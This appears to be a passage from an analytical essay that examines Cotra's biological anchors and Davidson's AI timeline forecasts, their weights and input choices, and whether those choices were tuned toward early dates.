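### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

Cotra's other three anchors use different biological quantities. The lifetime anchor treats childhood as the training run. Like one of Davidson's estimates, it starts from the roughly 10^24 operations that a brain performs in 30 years. Cotra raised this to a median of about 10^28 because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones and because nobody had yet built TAI by accident.

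The evolution anchor covers the possibility that researchers must repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. Animals with nerve cells have existed for a little over 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average one had about as much brainpower as a nematode worm, and that all those alive at any time together performed about 10^25 operations a second. The total is about 10^41 operations, a figure Davidson also used later.

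The genome anchor lies between these two. Evolution shaped the brain by selecting among genomes, which are compact sets of instructions for growing an organism. The human genome contains only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, and Cotra imagined a model that used as much computation as a brain but had only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. With so few parameters, the model would need far fewer training examples, but each example would have to last years, because a genome can only be judged by the creature that grows from it. The median estimate is about 10^33 FLOP.

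The medians in the table come from Epoch AI, and the weights come from Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights for the short and long horizons, apparently by mistake.

| Anchor | What the training resembles | Median operations, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
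| Genome | Genome-sized set of parameters, examples lasting years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first nerve cells | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor allows | – | 10% |

Even the short-horizon anchor requires about 300 million times as much computation as GPT-3. Including the uncertainty within each anchor, the whole distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

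### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra described the weights as the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Almost all the criticism she had received by 2021 was about them, usually from people who thought either that the lifetime anchor would work or that nothing less than the evolution anchor would.

Among the neural network anchors, Cotra treated the long horizon as a cautious default because, if all else failed, researchers could train a model directly on tasks that take a year. She expected them to find a method that needed less computation, so she gave the short and medium horizons more weight. The lifetime anchor got only 5% because it would require a real break from how machine learning worked. Across many tasks, models had always needed much more practice than people did. She reduced the weight on the genome anchor because few researchers were building anything like it,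 and the nearest attempts hadn't worked very well.

Cotra also lowered the probability that computation costing little in 2020 would be enough to train a transformative model. If $1 million had been enough, she argued, somebody would probably have done it already. The adjustment shrank as the price rose and disappeared at about $30 billion. People with very short timelines complained that this ruled out their view in advance, and Cotra agreed that it partly did. She guessed that her dates would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten, without this kind of reasoning and her related expectation that lucrative applications would appear before transformative AI.

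As a check, she gave all six anchors equal weight, then used only the three neural network anchors, again weighted equally. The median barely moved in either case.

Cotra gave the last 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor is too low. She let this shrink to 3% by 2100, to allow for breakthroughs that would make an impossible task possible but expensive, and divided the difference among the anchors. The reduction mostly affects the late part of the distribution. If the weight stayed at 10%, the probability for 2100 would be about 70% instead of about 80%.

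The other 90% depends on a belief that not everyone shares. Cotra assumed that some amount of computation within the biological range would let researchers who suddenly received it work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. A reader who gives that only a 10% chance can't get more than a 10% chance of TAI this century from the model, whatever the other inputs are. Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that spaceships will arrive when shipyards can build something as large as the moon. The trend in ship sizes may be real, but size isn't what keeps ships out of space.

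Filan asked why Cotra hadn't simply extrapolated from what AI could do at different dates. She replied that people can't agree on what to measure. She had heard one argument that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs and was therefore a thousand years away, and another that it had solved vision, movement, hearing and language, which now only had to be put together. Brains at least give the forecaster something roughly measurable. I think this is a fair defence of the method against extrapolating from AI's abilities, though it doesn't show whether the anchors are relevant.

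### Three trends that close the gap

In 2020, one dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so the training run estimated by the short-horizon anchor would have cost a quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make it affordable.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. It had recently been halving every three or four years, but she had heard promising things about new chips. She did not expect the trend to last forever. Computation had become about 10^12 times cheaper over the previous 75 years, and she guessed that it would become about a million times cheaper over the next 80, or half as many factors of ten.

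Spending had much more room to grow. The most expensive training run in a published paper, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had cost about $1 million. Cotra projected that spending would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double about every two years. She based the ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which suggested that a government might spend about 0.75% of national output each year for four years. TAI would probably be worth more than those projects, so she allowed a single training run to cost up to 1% of the annual output of the world's largest economy. Some critics called that limit absurdly high, and others thought it was much less than TAI would be worth.

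Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which is also the source of Davidson's 44-fold figure. They took six leading image recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 winner of the ImageNet contest. The computation required fell by half about every 16 months.

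Cotra used a slower rate, a halving every two to three years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reprints her reasons. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so large groups of researchers could work directly on reducing the computation it needed. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so progress on one would have to come as a by-product of other work. It might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to prefer adjusting the figure in the opposite direction.

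Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main component of the model. She also limited how far algorithms could improve under each anchor, to between one and five factors of ten, and told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on". Yet when she removed algorithmic progress from her spreadsheet during the interview, the probability for 2036 dropped from about 20% to 12%. Later measurements of the rate were well above her assumption.

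### One anchor worked through to a date

The medium horizon has the largest weight, so it makes a good example. Its median of 3 × 10^34 operations would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the number of operations at the same pace, in the middle of Cotra's range, the cost falls to a quarter every two and a half years. Meanwhile, the largest budget doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025 until it reaches 1% of American output. That output was about $21 trillion in 2020, and Cotra expected it to grow by 3% a year.

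| Year | Cost of the training run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $19 quadrillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $1.2 quadrillion | $6 billion |
| 2035 | $73 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | $4.6 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2045 | $290 billion | $440 billion |

In this simple version, the budget overtakes the cost shortly before 2045. Cotra's dates are somewhat later because her spreadsheet has smoother curves and spending doesn't reach the 1% ceiling until about 2050.

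To get a probability instead of a single date, she repeated the comparison for every amount of computation that an anchor allows. The medium horizon anchor, for example, has a weight of 30%. If a project in some year could afford the computation required in 40% of that anchor's possibilities, the anchor contributes 40% of 30%, or 12 percentage points. The sum over all the anchors is the probability that a transformative model is affordable by that year.

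Alexander was bothered that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, as did a survey of AI researchers and the forecasting site Metaculus, even though most of the inputs were rough guesses and the anchors differed by many factors of ten. The table also helps show why the agreement between the anchors is less remarkable than it looks. Exponential trends turn huge differences in cost into short differences in time. In 2035 the training run costs about 2,300 times the largest budget, but ten years later the budget covers it. An error of a factor of a thousand in an anchor would therefore move its date by only about a decade.

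Someone who wanted the report to confirm short timelines would have to cut the anchor more than two-thousandfold to bring the medium-horizon date forward to 2035 with that change alone, and readers would notice. Small changes to the growth rates would be a much easier way to move the date, since they compound every year.

### The results, and the two figures for 2036

Cotra told Filan that the computed median was 2053, though most summaries give 2052. Epoch AI lists a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, partly to avoid suggesting more precision than she had, and moved it to 2040 two years later.

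She also tested how much the median moved when she changed the inputs. The earliest median she considered plausible was 2040, and the latest was 2080. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called the method the most informative forecast of TAI he knew, but he considered its complexity and many uncertain assumptions to be weaknesses.

Cotra, like Davidson, paid particular attention to 2036 to test Karnofsky's claim from 2016. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives 18% for that year, which matches the model's direct output. That output was 17.4% on Cotra's chart, and she rounded it to 20% when she talked to Filan. The 15% that is also cited for 2036 is Cotra's own final estimate.

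The biological anchors model only calculates when someone could afford to train a transformative AI model, which may not be when transformative AI (TAI) arrives. TAI could arrive later if the project lacks suitable data or training environments, the trained model is too unreliable to use, a government steps in, or a very large training run takes years to finish. It could arrive earlier if a collection of cheaper, specialised systems has the same effect, or if a model is superhuman at some important tasks but poor at others.

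Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out around the median. She thought the obstacles mattered more in the near term, because researchers would have had little time to overcome them or find cheaper routes. She therefore treated the model's early probabilities as a little too high and its late ones as too low. Lowering 17% or 18% to 15% fits that view.

### How a late median can leave a substantial early chance

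A 15% or 18% chance of TAI within 16 years is compatible with a median about 30 years away, and is lower than many simple forecasts would give. A forecaster who, like Ann, assumes the same chance every year, but whose median is 32 years away, has to give TAI a 29% chance within the first 16. Cotra's early figure is lower because her model makes TAI unlikely in the first years and much more likely in the 2030s and 2040s.

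Most of the early probability comes from the anchors with lower compute requirements. Under the simple trends used above, the largest project in 2036 could afford the equivalent of about 3 × 10^31 operations with 2020 methods. That is thousands of times the median for the lifetime anchor, so this anchor would contribute most of its five percentage points. It is about a third of the median for the short-horizon anchor, which would contribute somewhat less than half of its 20 points. The rest would come from the lower compute estimates under the genome and medium-horizon anchors. The long-horizon and evolution anchors would add almost nothing, but their combined weight of 25% helps to keep the median late.

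The median and the early probability depend on different parts of the model. Doubling the weight on the lifetime anchor, with the extra 5% taken from the medium horizon, could raise the probability of TAI by 2036 by several percentage points while moving the median by only a few years. When Cotra tried equal weights, the median stayed almost the same, but the chance of TAI within five or ten years changed considerably. She told Filan that she trusted the median most of all the results, but that Open Philanthropy was more interested in the early years.

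## Did the authors' discretionary choices lean towards early dates?

Both reports rely on inputs the authors had to choose with little data. If either author had tuned a framework to confirm short timelines, most of those choices should produce earlier forecasts than the alternatives would. A simple test is to change one choice at a time and see whether the forecast becomes earlier or later.

### Davidson's choices

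The table covers the choices that most affected Davidson's figure for 2036. The three rows on impossibility, trials and the start date are approximate because they come from redoing his final calculation by hand, changing one input each time.

| Choice | Alternative | Chosen | Effect on the chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/2, as in Laplace's rule | 1/300 | Lowered it from 20% to 4.2%, counting calendar years |
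| Chance that AGI is impossible | None | 10% | Lowered it from about 8.5% to 7.5% |
| What counts as a trial | Calendar years only | Years, research and computation, weighted equally | Raised it from about 4% to 7.5% |
| Start date | 1956 only | 15% weight on about 2000 | Raised it from about 6% to 7.5% |
| Normal growth of a research field | 8.6% a year | 4.3% a year | Raised it from 5.1% to 8%, counting researcher-years |
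| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | Raised it from 5.8% to 7.9%, counting researcher-years |
| What AI could not yet do in 2021 | Assume no AGI by 2025 | Left out | Raised it from 4.6% to 8% |

Five of the seven choices raised the estimate, but replacing Laplace's rule lowered it and had by far the largest effect. Davidson deserves only a little credit for that, since hardly anyone would defend a rule that gave AGI even odds of arriving in the first year of research. The first-trial probability he chose after rejecting 1/2 is more telling. His reference classes gave three direct estimates, 1/50, 1/170 and 1/300, and he settled on the lowest, even though he said he preferred the higher end of his range. A value of 1/100, also within that range, would have raised the calendar-year estimate from 4.2% to 8.9%.

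Nearly everything he added after that raised the number, which roughly doubled. He had good reason to allow for the rapid growth of AI research and computation, but the size of the increase depends on debatable inputs. The 4.3% growth rate is an average for American research as a whole, and Davidson acknowledged that a few large, slow-growing fields might be lowering it. He also assumed that five doublings of computation were worth one doubling of research, although his evidence suggested 5.5 and he suspected that even this was too low. If the true number were ten, that method would give about 6% instead of 10%.

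Davidson's framework could have produced much higher figures than his headline 8%. The most aggressive case in his summary, which counts computation and combines a high first-trial probability with a late start date, gives 28%. He reported that result in a table rather than using it as the headline.

Even a 28% chance of AGI over 16 years is far from a very short timeline. The method lowers its estimate to account for 64 years of failure to build AGI, so it would have been a poor choice for someone trying to confirm that AGI was imminent.

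### Cotra's choices

Cotra's choices are easier to compare by their effect on a date. In the simple version of her model worked through earlier, the medium-horizon training run becomes affordable in about 2044. Most rows of the next table show how changing one input moves that date. They use her rate of algorithmic progress for this anchor, which halves the computation needed every two years instead of every 2.5, but the date before any input is changed is still about 2044. Except in the row on algorithms, they also keep her assumption that better algorithms can cut this computation by at most a factor of a thousand.

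| Choice | Alternative | Chosen | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | The computing power of a brain | Ten times as much | Delayed the date from 2038 to 2044 |
| Algorithmic progress | Computation needed halves every 16 months, with no limit | Halves every two years, with a limit | Delayed the date from 2039 to 2044 |
| Price of computation in 2020 | What large companies paid for the newest chips, perhaps a tenth as much | The rental price of an older chip | Delayed the date from 2040 to 2044 |
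| Cheap training runs | No adjustment | Less likely to be enough, since nobody had succeeded | Delayed the overall median by five to ten years, by Cotra's guess, together with a related assumption |
| Chance that every anchor is too low | None | 10%, falling to 3% by 2100 | Delayed the overall median by two or three years |
| Future price of computation | Halves every 3.5 years | Halves every 2.5 years | Brought the date forward from 2052 to 2044 |
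| Spending on the largest training run | $35 million in 2024, doubling every 8.4 years | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years up to 1% of American output | Brought the date forward from 2065 to 2044 |

Most of these choices delayed the date, some of them by several years. Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress is especially hard to reconcile with a search for early dates. She assumed the slowest progress for the anchors that needed the least computation. The computation required halved every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor, every three for the short-horizon anchor, and every two for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the report's reason, which is that if little computation is already enough, there is less left to save. That is sensible, but it lowers the probability of AI in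 the years that matter to someone who expects it soon.

The limit on algorithmic progress affected the date more than the rate did. If the computation needed for the medium-horizon anchor halves every 16 months but can fall only a thousandfold in total, the date doesn't change, because Cotra's slower rate also reaches that limit by 2040. Without the limit, the faster rate brings the date forward by about five years.

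Cotra's assumption about spending is the clearest example of a choice that favoured early dates. She reasoned that by 2040 a large technology company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model. Such companies already held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, and each could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of its market value of about $1 trillion. The final training run might cost $100 billion of the total. To reach that from $1 billion in 2025, spending on a training run would have to double roughly every two years. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she said a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

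She was also optimistic about hardware, projecting that prices would fall faster than they recently had. She said these forecasts were the numbers in the report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the industry's own projections.

### What outside forecasters put into the model

The lower spending figures in the table come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About 30 of its 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, answered the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs. They expected slower growth in spending than she did and a slower fall in hardware prices, which would halve every 4.1 years. But they expected algorithms to improve faster, with the computation needed halving every 1.6 years.

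Hadshar and the institute put these three forecasts into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of how much computation TAI would need. The median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. With the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs it was about 2065, and with their most conservative it was after 2100. The chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050 dropped from 46% to 20%. Most of the change came from spending and hardware prices.

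This is the best evidence that Cotra's choices leaned towards early dates, since people outside her organisation would have made several of them differently. But their numbers were not obviously better. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates already showed that the superforecasters' figure for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was too low, even though they made their forecasts two years after Cotra made hers. They also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, and her revised estimate was closer. On one team, five of the eight people who forecast hardware prices had relied on faulty data. Some of the gap also arose because the tournament's questions differed from Cotra's. They covered retail chip prices, while she allowed for the discounts that large buyers get, and progress in image recognition, which she expected to be faster than progress towards TAI.

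The superforecasters didn't accept the rest of the model either. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, under a definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. Cotra's model gave about 35% when run with their inputs.

### A median of 2030 from the same spreadsheet

Changing only the weights on the anchors can also move the forecast by decades. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* reports that putting all the weight on the evolution anchor gives a median of about 2090, while every other approach gives a median of 2060 or earlier. Under the simple trends used for the table, the compute implied by the lifetime anchor alone would be affordable by about 2028.

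Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, changed the model more thoroughly. He recalled years later that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, set each parameter to what he thought was right, and got a median of about 2030. In the discussion under *Draft report on AI timelines*, he had argued that TAI probably needed much less computation than Cotra thought, and that the requirement might fall faster than she projected. But he admired the framework. He compared it to a climate model, and liked that people who disagreed with Cotra could express their view by changing an input. For example, someone who thought data was the main bottleneck could raise the computation requirement and make it fall more slowly.

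Yudkowsky saw the same flexibility as a defect. If biological anchors can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, he asked Kokotajlo, "why not admit that the intuition comes first"? On this view, the forecaster starts with a date and picks parameters that produce it, so the model adds only an appearance of rigour. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think his intuition had come first, and that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people have a strong tendency to fit models to what they already believe. Intuition still had a central role in his own models, he said, and he promised to say so more loudly in future.

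His account is plausible, but nobody can check it, because it rests on his memory of his own thinking. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for the inputs that no evidence could settle in 2020, above all how much computation TAI would need. It is weaker for the price of chips or the rate of algorithmic progress, which people who disagree can measure. A spreadsheet that separates the two kinds of input at least lets them see where they disagree, which a date alone doesn't.

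The objection also supports the short-timelines version of the charge less than it may appear to. If Yudkowsky is right that the model mostly returns what its user already believed, then Cotra's result is weak evidence about AI but useful evidence about what she expected. The model may well have confirmed her expectations, but she got a median near 2050 from a spreadsheet that could have given her 2030, so she wasn't expecting very early AI.

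### Judging inputs by their outputs

Davidson was open about working backwards to some extent. He wrote that he sometimes used judgements about what probability of AGI was reasonable to constrain the inputs, and that he was aiming for "reflective equilibrium", the philosophers' term for adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. You may revise an attractive principle because it has an absurd consequence, or give up a judgement because it conflicts with everything else you believe.

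This is acceptable in itself, because people are bad at judging an abstract quantity such as a first-trial probability, and translating the number into something more familiar helps. Davidson rejected Laplace's rule because of what it implied about the first ten years of AI research. In another check, he gave a 20% initial weight to AGI being impossible and looked at how much that weight would grow after 64 years of failure. It rose to 29% with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and to 67% with 1/10. He thought it implausible that the lack of AGI so far should be such strong evidence of impossibility, and took this as a good reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

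Those checks use judgements about the past, or about what failure can prove. The danger is greater when the judgement concerns the very number the report is supposed to estimate, and there is at least one such case, in a footnote. Davidson could have combined two biological guesses. One was that AGI would need at least 10^21 operations, and the other was that it had an even chance of arriving by the time a project used 10^24. Together, they put half the probability into a gap of only three factors of ten, most of which GPT-3 had already crossed, and give a 30–50% chance of AGI by 2036.

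Davidson decided against the combination. He thought that the guesses rested on conflicting ideas about how much computing power AGI would need, and that such speculative claims couldn't justify so much confidence. He also objected to the very high probabilities. Only this third reason assumes that 30–50% is too high, and someone with short timelines would not have shared that assumption. So prior belief did enter the framework, as critics of such forecasts suspect, but in this case it removed a high estimate.

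Davidson said that he "sometimes" did this but did not list the occasions, so readers can't tell how often it happened. He could have written down the inputs before calculating anything, published the result, and then explained each later revision. That would have taken little effort and let readers separate what the reference classes implied from what he found believable.

### Roodman's review of how Cotra combined the anchors

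David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, reviewed Cotra's report in April 2020, five months before she released it. His main criticism was of how she combined the anchors. They contradict one another, since a model that needs 10^41 operations can't also need 10^28, and Cotra dealt with this by taking a weighted average. Roodman called that pragmatic and humble but thought it threw away information, because if all the anchors are measurements of the same quantity, a forecaster should look for the value that best reconciles them.

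The standard way to combine independent measurements is to multiply their probability distributions and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. Suppose one method puts the computation needed for TAI at about 10^30 operations and another puts it at about 10^36, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging the two distributions gives a wide one that covers both, while multiplying them gives a narrower one centred on 10^33, a value that is not very likely under either method. Both results have a median of 10^33, but the chance that 10^31 operations would be enough is about 35% with averaging and only 8% with multiplication.

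Averaging is therefore another choice that tends to raise the probability of early AI, even when it doesn't change the median. It also raises the probability of very late AI, so it is an odd choice for someone who wants to show that AI is close, though it would suit someone who wants to show that early AI can't be ruled out.

Readers of the review objected that multiplication makes no sense here. Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model will be like, so if the short-horizon hypothesis is true, the long-horizon one is false. Uncertainty about which is true is no reason to believe something in between. The objection seems right about the horizons, and it is a good defence of averaging in general.

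Roodman, however, used the mathematics to argue for a single framework with two levels of training, and didn't want anyone to multiply the distributions mechanically. The lower level is the training of one network, which resembles an animal growing up. The higher level is researchers' search for a good design by trying many networks, which resembles evolution over many animals. This would make the lifetime and evolution anchors parts of one process, but Cotra kept them separate. Roodman's review became public in September 2022, in a folder with other reviews of the report.

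### Choices that left no record

The tables include only choices that the authors described and alternatives that somebody thought of. Both reports went through drafts, and readers can see very little of what changed. Davidson's central figure was about 7% in the version Halpern reviewed and 8% in the published one. In a footnote, Davidson mentions an earlier analysis that counted each 1% fall in the price of computation as a trial. He replaced it with one that also includes growth in spending, because spending was likely to rise and the new definition used more information. He didn't give the old result. With his other inputs unchanged, it would have been roughly 5%, compared with about 10% for the replacement. His explanation is reasonable, but a reader who suspected him of tuning would want to know how many other analyses he had dropped, and their results.

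Cotra's draft is no easier to trace. She wrote most of it before July and released it before fully incorporating the feedback she had received since then. There is no public list of the weights she considered before choosing the final ones.

Authors also make choices without noticing, and these can move dates earlier or later. Cotra seems to have made one when she set the price of computation. Two years later, Hadshar reports, she listed three reasons her price was too high: the newest chip was two to three times better value than the one she had used, large companies paid a half or a third of the rental price, and developers had learned to use more of each chip's capacity. Together these made her price six to fourteen times too high, which put her dates a few years too late.

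A mistake of this kind could affect both forecasts, because they share important inputs. Davidson took past and future prices of computation from Cotra's draft, along with her high-end projection of spending. Both relied on Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

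## Could modest probabilities still support a conclusion held beforehand?

Someone who makes the funding version of the charge can agree that Davidson and Cotra never tried to show that AI was imminent. On this view, Open Philanthropy needed only a chance of early AI large enough to justify the attention it was already giving the cause, and about 10% by 2036 would have been sufficient. Davidson later gave AGI an 8% chance by that year, and Cotra gave TAI 15% or 18%.

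The full argument is that Open Philanthropy had reached its conclusion before the research began, and that its staff tested that conclusion using a date that came from their own boss. A result near 10% was enough to act on. The two reports relied on some of the same inputs and colleagues, and their authors gave reasons for rejecting very low probabilities. Each of these claims is at least partly true, but some support the accusation much less than others.

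### The view that came before the research

In his 2016 statement, Karnofsky also wrote that he was "fairly (not highly) confident" that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy repeated the 10% figure in a short note on the meaning of TAI and called the view "very contentious".

Karnofsky later explained in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* why Open Philanthropy wanted longer reports. He said that beliefs about AI were already behind many of its decisions, but the reasoning existed only in conversations, whiteboard sketches and private documents. It "felt very unhealthy" to him to bet so much on reasoning that no sceptic could read and criticise. Open Philanthropy therefore began a project called worldview investigations, which led to the forecasts by Cotra and Davidson.

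This order of events is a reason for suspicion, since people who write up the case for a decision they have already made tend to judge it favourably. But an organisation that only wanted reassurance could have kept its reasoning private. Publishing it gave critics specific numbers to attack.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion to the 2016 statement, Karnofsky also worried that he was in an "echo chamber" and that his technical advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his views too strongly. His team had asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, making a special effort to find sceptics, and had spoken to 25 of them. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. However, a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the team probably missed some of the people most likely to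 disagree.

### The choice of 2036

Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's. That date suits an honest test and a search for agreement equally well, so what he did with the result tells us more than the date does. Someone who wanted agreement would have kept adjusting the framework until it gave at least 10%. Davidson published 8%, using a first-trial probability of 1/300, when he could easily have reached 10%. Redoing his final calculation by hand with 1/100, which is still within the range he favoured, gives almost exactly 10%.

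The shortfall is weaker evidence than it looks, because an 8% chance of AGI is compatible with a 10% chance of TAI. Davidson also thought only the first digit of his results was meaningful. His range of 1% to 18% included both Karnofsky's 10% and the 1% that Karnofsky was highly confident an investigation would support. Almost any central estimate between 5% and 15% would have looked like rough agreement.

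A result below 5% would have been harder to read that way. Karnofsky claimed that he could tell a 10% chance from a 5% one in this area. For example, he gave meat grown from stem cells at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and said that TAI was more likely. Davidson's figure of 4.6%, which assumes that AGI will not arrive by 2025, is below 5%. It would have been an awkward headline figure for a report that people were going to compare with Karnofsky's estimate.

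### When a chance of 10% is enough

Karnofsky had said openly that a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was enough. In his view, the stakes were so much higher than those of any American policy issue the organisation had examined that they outweighed the 90% chance that the technology would not arrive in that time. This was a demanding comparison, since he had considered policy changes that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He treated 20 years as urgent because philanthropy often works by helping a new field to grow, which is slow.

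Karnofsky would have kept AI as a focus area even without the 10% view, so the motive for tuning concerned how much effort the organisation gave to the cause. In that first year, he expected that effort to be senior staff time more than money.

The made-up choice in Davidson's reply to Halpern shows how the stakes change the probability a funder needs. Investing returns 3 if AGI is near, and not investing returns a certain 1. A funder who maximises expected value should therefore invest only if the chance that AGI is near is above 1/3, so an 8% chance is far too low.

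But suppose the return when AGI is near is some larger number, V. The funder should now invest whenever

p × V > 1

V has to be more than 10 if p is 10%, more than 12.5 if p is 8%, and more than 100 if p is 1%. Nobody can estimate the stakes of transformative AI to within 25%, so the difference between 8% and 10% would hardly ever change the decision, though a fall to 1% might well change it.

Halpern preferred a rule based on regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice available. The funder keeps several probability estimates, each with a weight, and calculates the average regret of each choice under each estimate. The funder then multiplies each average by that estimate's weight and picks the choice whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

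This can lead to a different decision, for example when V is 10 and the probabilities are Davidson's low, central and high estimates for 2036. Investing causes a regret of 1 if AGI turns out to be far away, while not investing causes a regret of 9 if it is near.

| Chance that AGI is near | Average regret of investing | Average regret of not investing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 8% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
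| 18% | 0.82 | 1.62 |

At the central estimate of 8%, investing returns an average of 0.8, less than the 1 invested, so a funder who maximises expected value keeps the money. If the three estimates have equal weight, the regret rule favours investing, because the largest regret is 0.99 for investing and 1.62 for not investing. But Davidson considered his low and high estimates quite extreme. If each gets half the weight of the central one, the largest weighted regrets become 0.92 for investing and 0.81 for not investing, so the rule favours keeping the money, as expected value does.

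So the critic is right that a funder can have good reason to act on a modest probability, and under Halpern's rule even on one that looks too small. But this also weakens the motive for tuning the estimate. The accusation only makes sense if the funder would act on a 10% chance but hesitate at 1%. If the stakes are so large that a 1% chance would justify the same spending, the funder had no need to raise the estimate to 10%.

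Karnofsky seems to have been that kind of funder. He had argued against "Pascal's Mugging", philosophers' name for letting a tiny, poorly supported chance of an enormous payoff override everything else. He did not accept that failing to prove a probability very low was a reason to think it reasonably high. He therefore plausibly needed a probability near 10%, but he had also committed himself to a standard that research could show he had not met.

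### Shared inputs and shared colleagues

Most of Davidson's computation-based estimate uses Cotra's figures for prices and spending and Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Even his late start date of 2000 depends on Carlsmith's figure.

The same people also read each other's work. Carlsmith, Roodman and Cotra all commented on Davidson's report. Cotra's draft came out six months before Davidson published, so he already knew her result.

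About a third of his central figure depends on computation-based estimates, which use inputs he shares with Cotra. Without those estimates, and with the other weights in the same proportions, the figure drops from 7.5% to about 5%. The remainder comes from calendar years, the growth of AI research and the record of other ambitious projects, none of which he took from Cotra.

Small research teams normally share inputs, and outsiders can check some of them, such as the past price of computation. The overlap doesn't suggest that anyone tuned the result. But it does mean that Davidson's 8% is only partly independent support for a substantial chance of early AI. Someone defending Open Philanthropy also can't count the two modest forecasts as separate evidence against the charge, because a shared bias or mistaken input would affect both.

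### Reasons to reject very low probabilities

Davidson argued that the failure to build AGI since 1956 could not by itself justify a probability much below 5%. That conclusion is useful to an organisation answering people who think early AI is too unlikely to bother with, and Karnofsky used the research this way. In Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, he listed forecasts based only on years of effort and investment under the "burden of proof", as part of a reply to readers who think such a dramatic claim needs unusually strong evidence. He summarised Cotra's model as giving more than a 10% chance by 2036, the same threshold he had named in 2016.

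He made a related case in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, which he wrote mainly for sceptics and people unsure what to make of Cotra's method. He accepted most of the specific weaknesses they had pointed out but still valued the method for setting limits on when TAI might arrive. A funder can use a forecast like this to show that early AI is plausible without committing to a particular date, which fits the critic's account well.

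Davidson's own arguments were more balanced than this use of them suggests. One of his supplementary documents is titled "Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying", and another "Don't expect too many very high impact technologies to be developed". In the first, he argues for a lower limit of 1/3000 on the first-trial probability. With calendar years as trials, that limit gives AGI about a 0.5% chance by 2036, so the argument excludes only probabilities below 0.5% and is of little help to a funder who needs 10%.

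He also warned readers against assuming that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again, a common mistake that makes events look too close. Applied to the 64 years without AGI, this assumption would give even odds of its arrival by about 2085, well before Davidson's own median. He compared it to guessing that a building will come down next month because it has stood for a month, when we know that most buildings last much longer.

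He also did not treat very low probabilities as absurd. He described a model in which AGI needs 100 separate achievements and a century of effort would almost certainly fail. He thought it reasonable to give this model some weight but unreasonable to be confident in it. The summary includes his low estimate of 1% next to the 8%.

### What a result says about how people got it

A forecast is evidence of tuning if it was more likely to come out that way with tuning than without. The likelihood ratio measures this:

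likelihood ratio = chance of the result with tuning ÷ chance of the result without tuning

To update a belief, express it as odds and multiply by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief where it was.

A reader might initially see a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that Cotra tuned her model to show very short timelines. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Without tuning, the model might have a 30% chance of giving a median within five years of 2050. With that kind of tuning, the chance might be only 2%, because someone with that aim would have kept changing the inputs. The likelihood ratio is 2/30, or 1/15, so the odds of such tuning fall to 1 to 60, a probability of under 2%.

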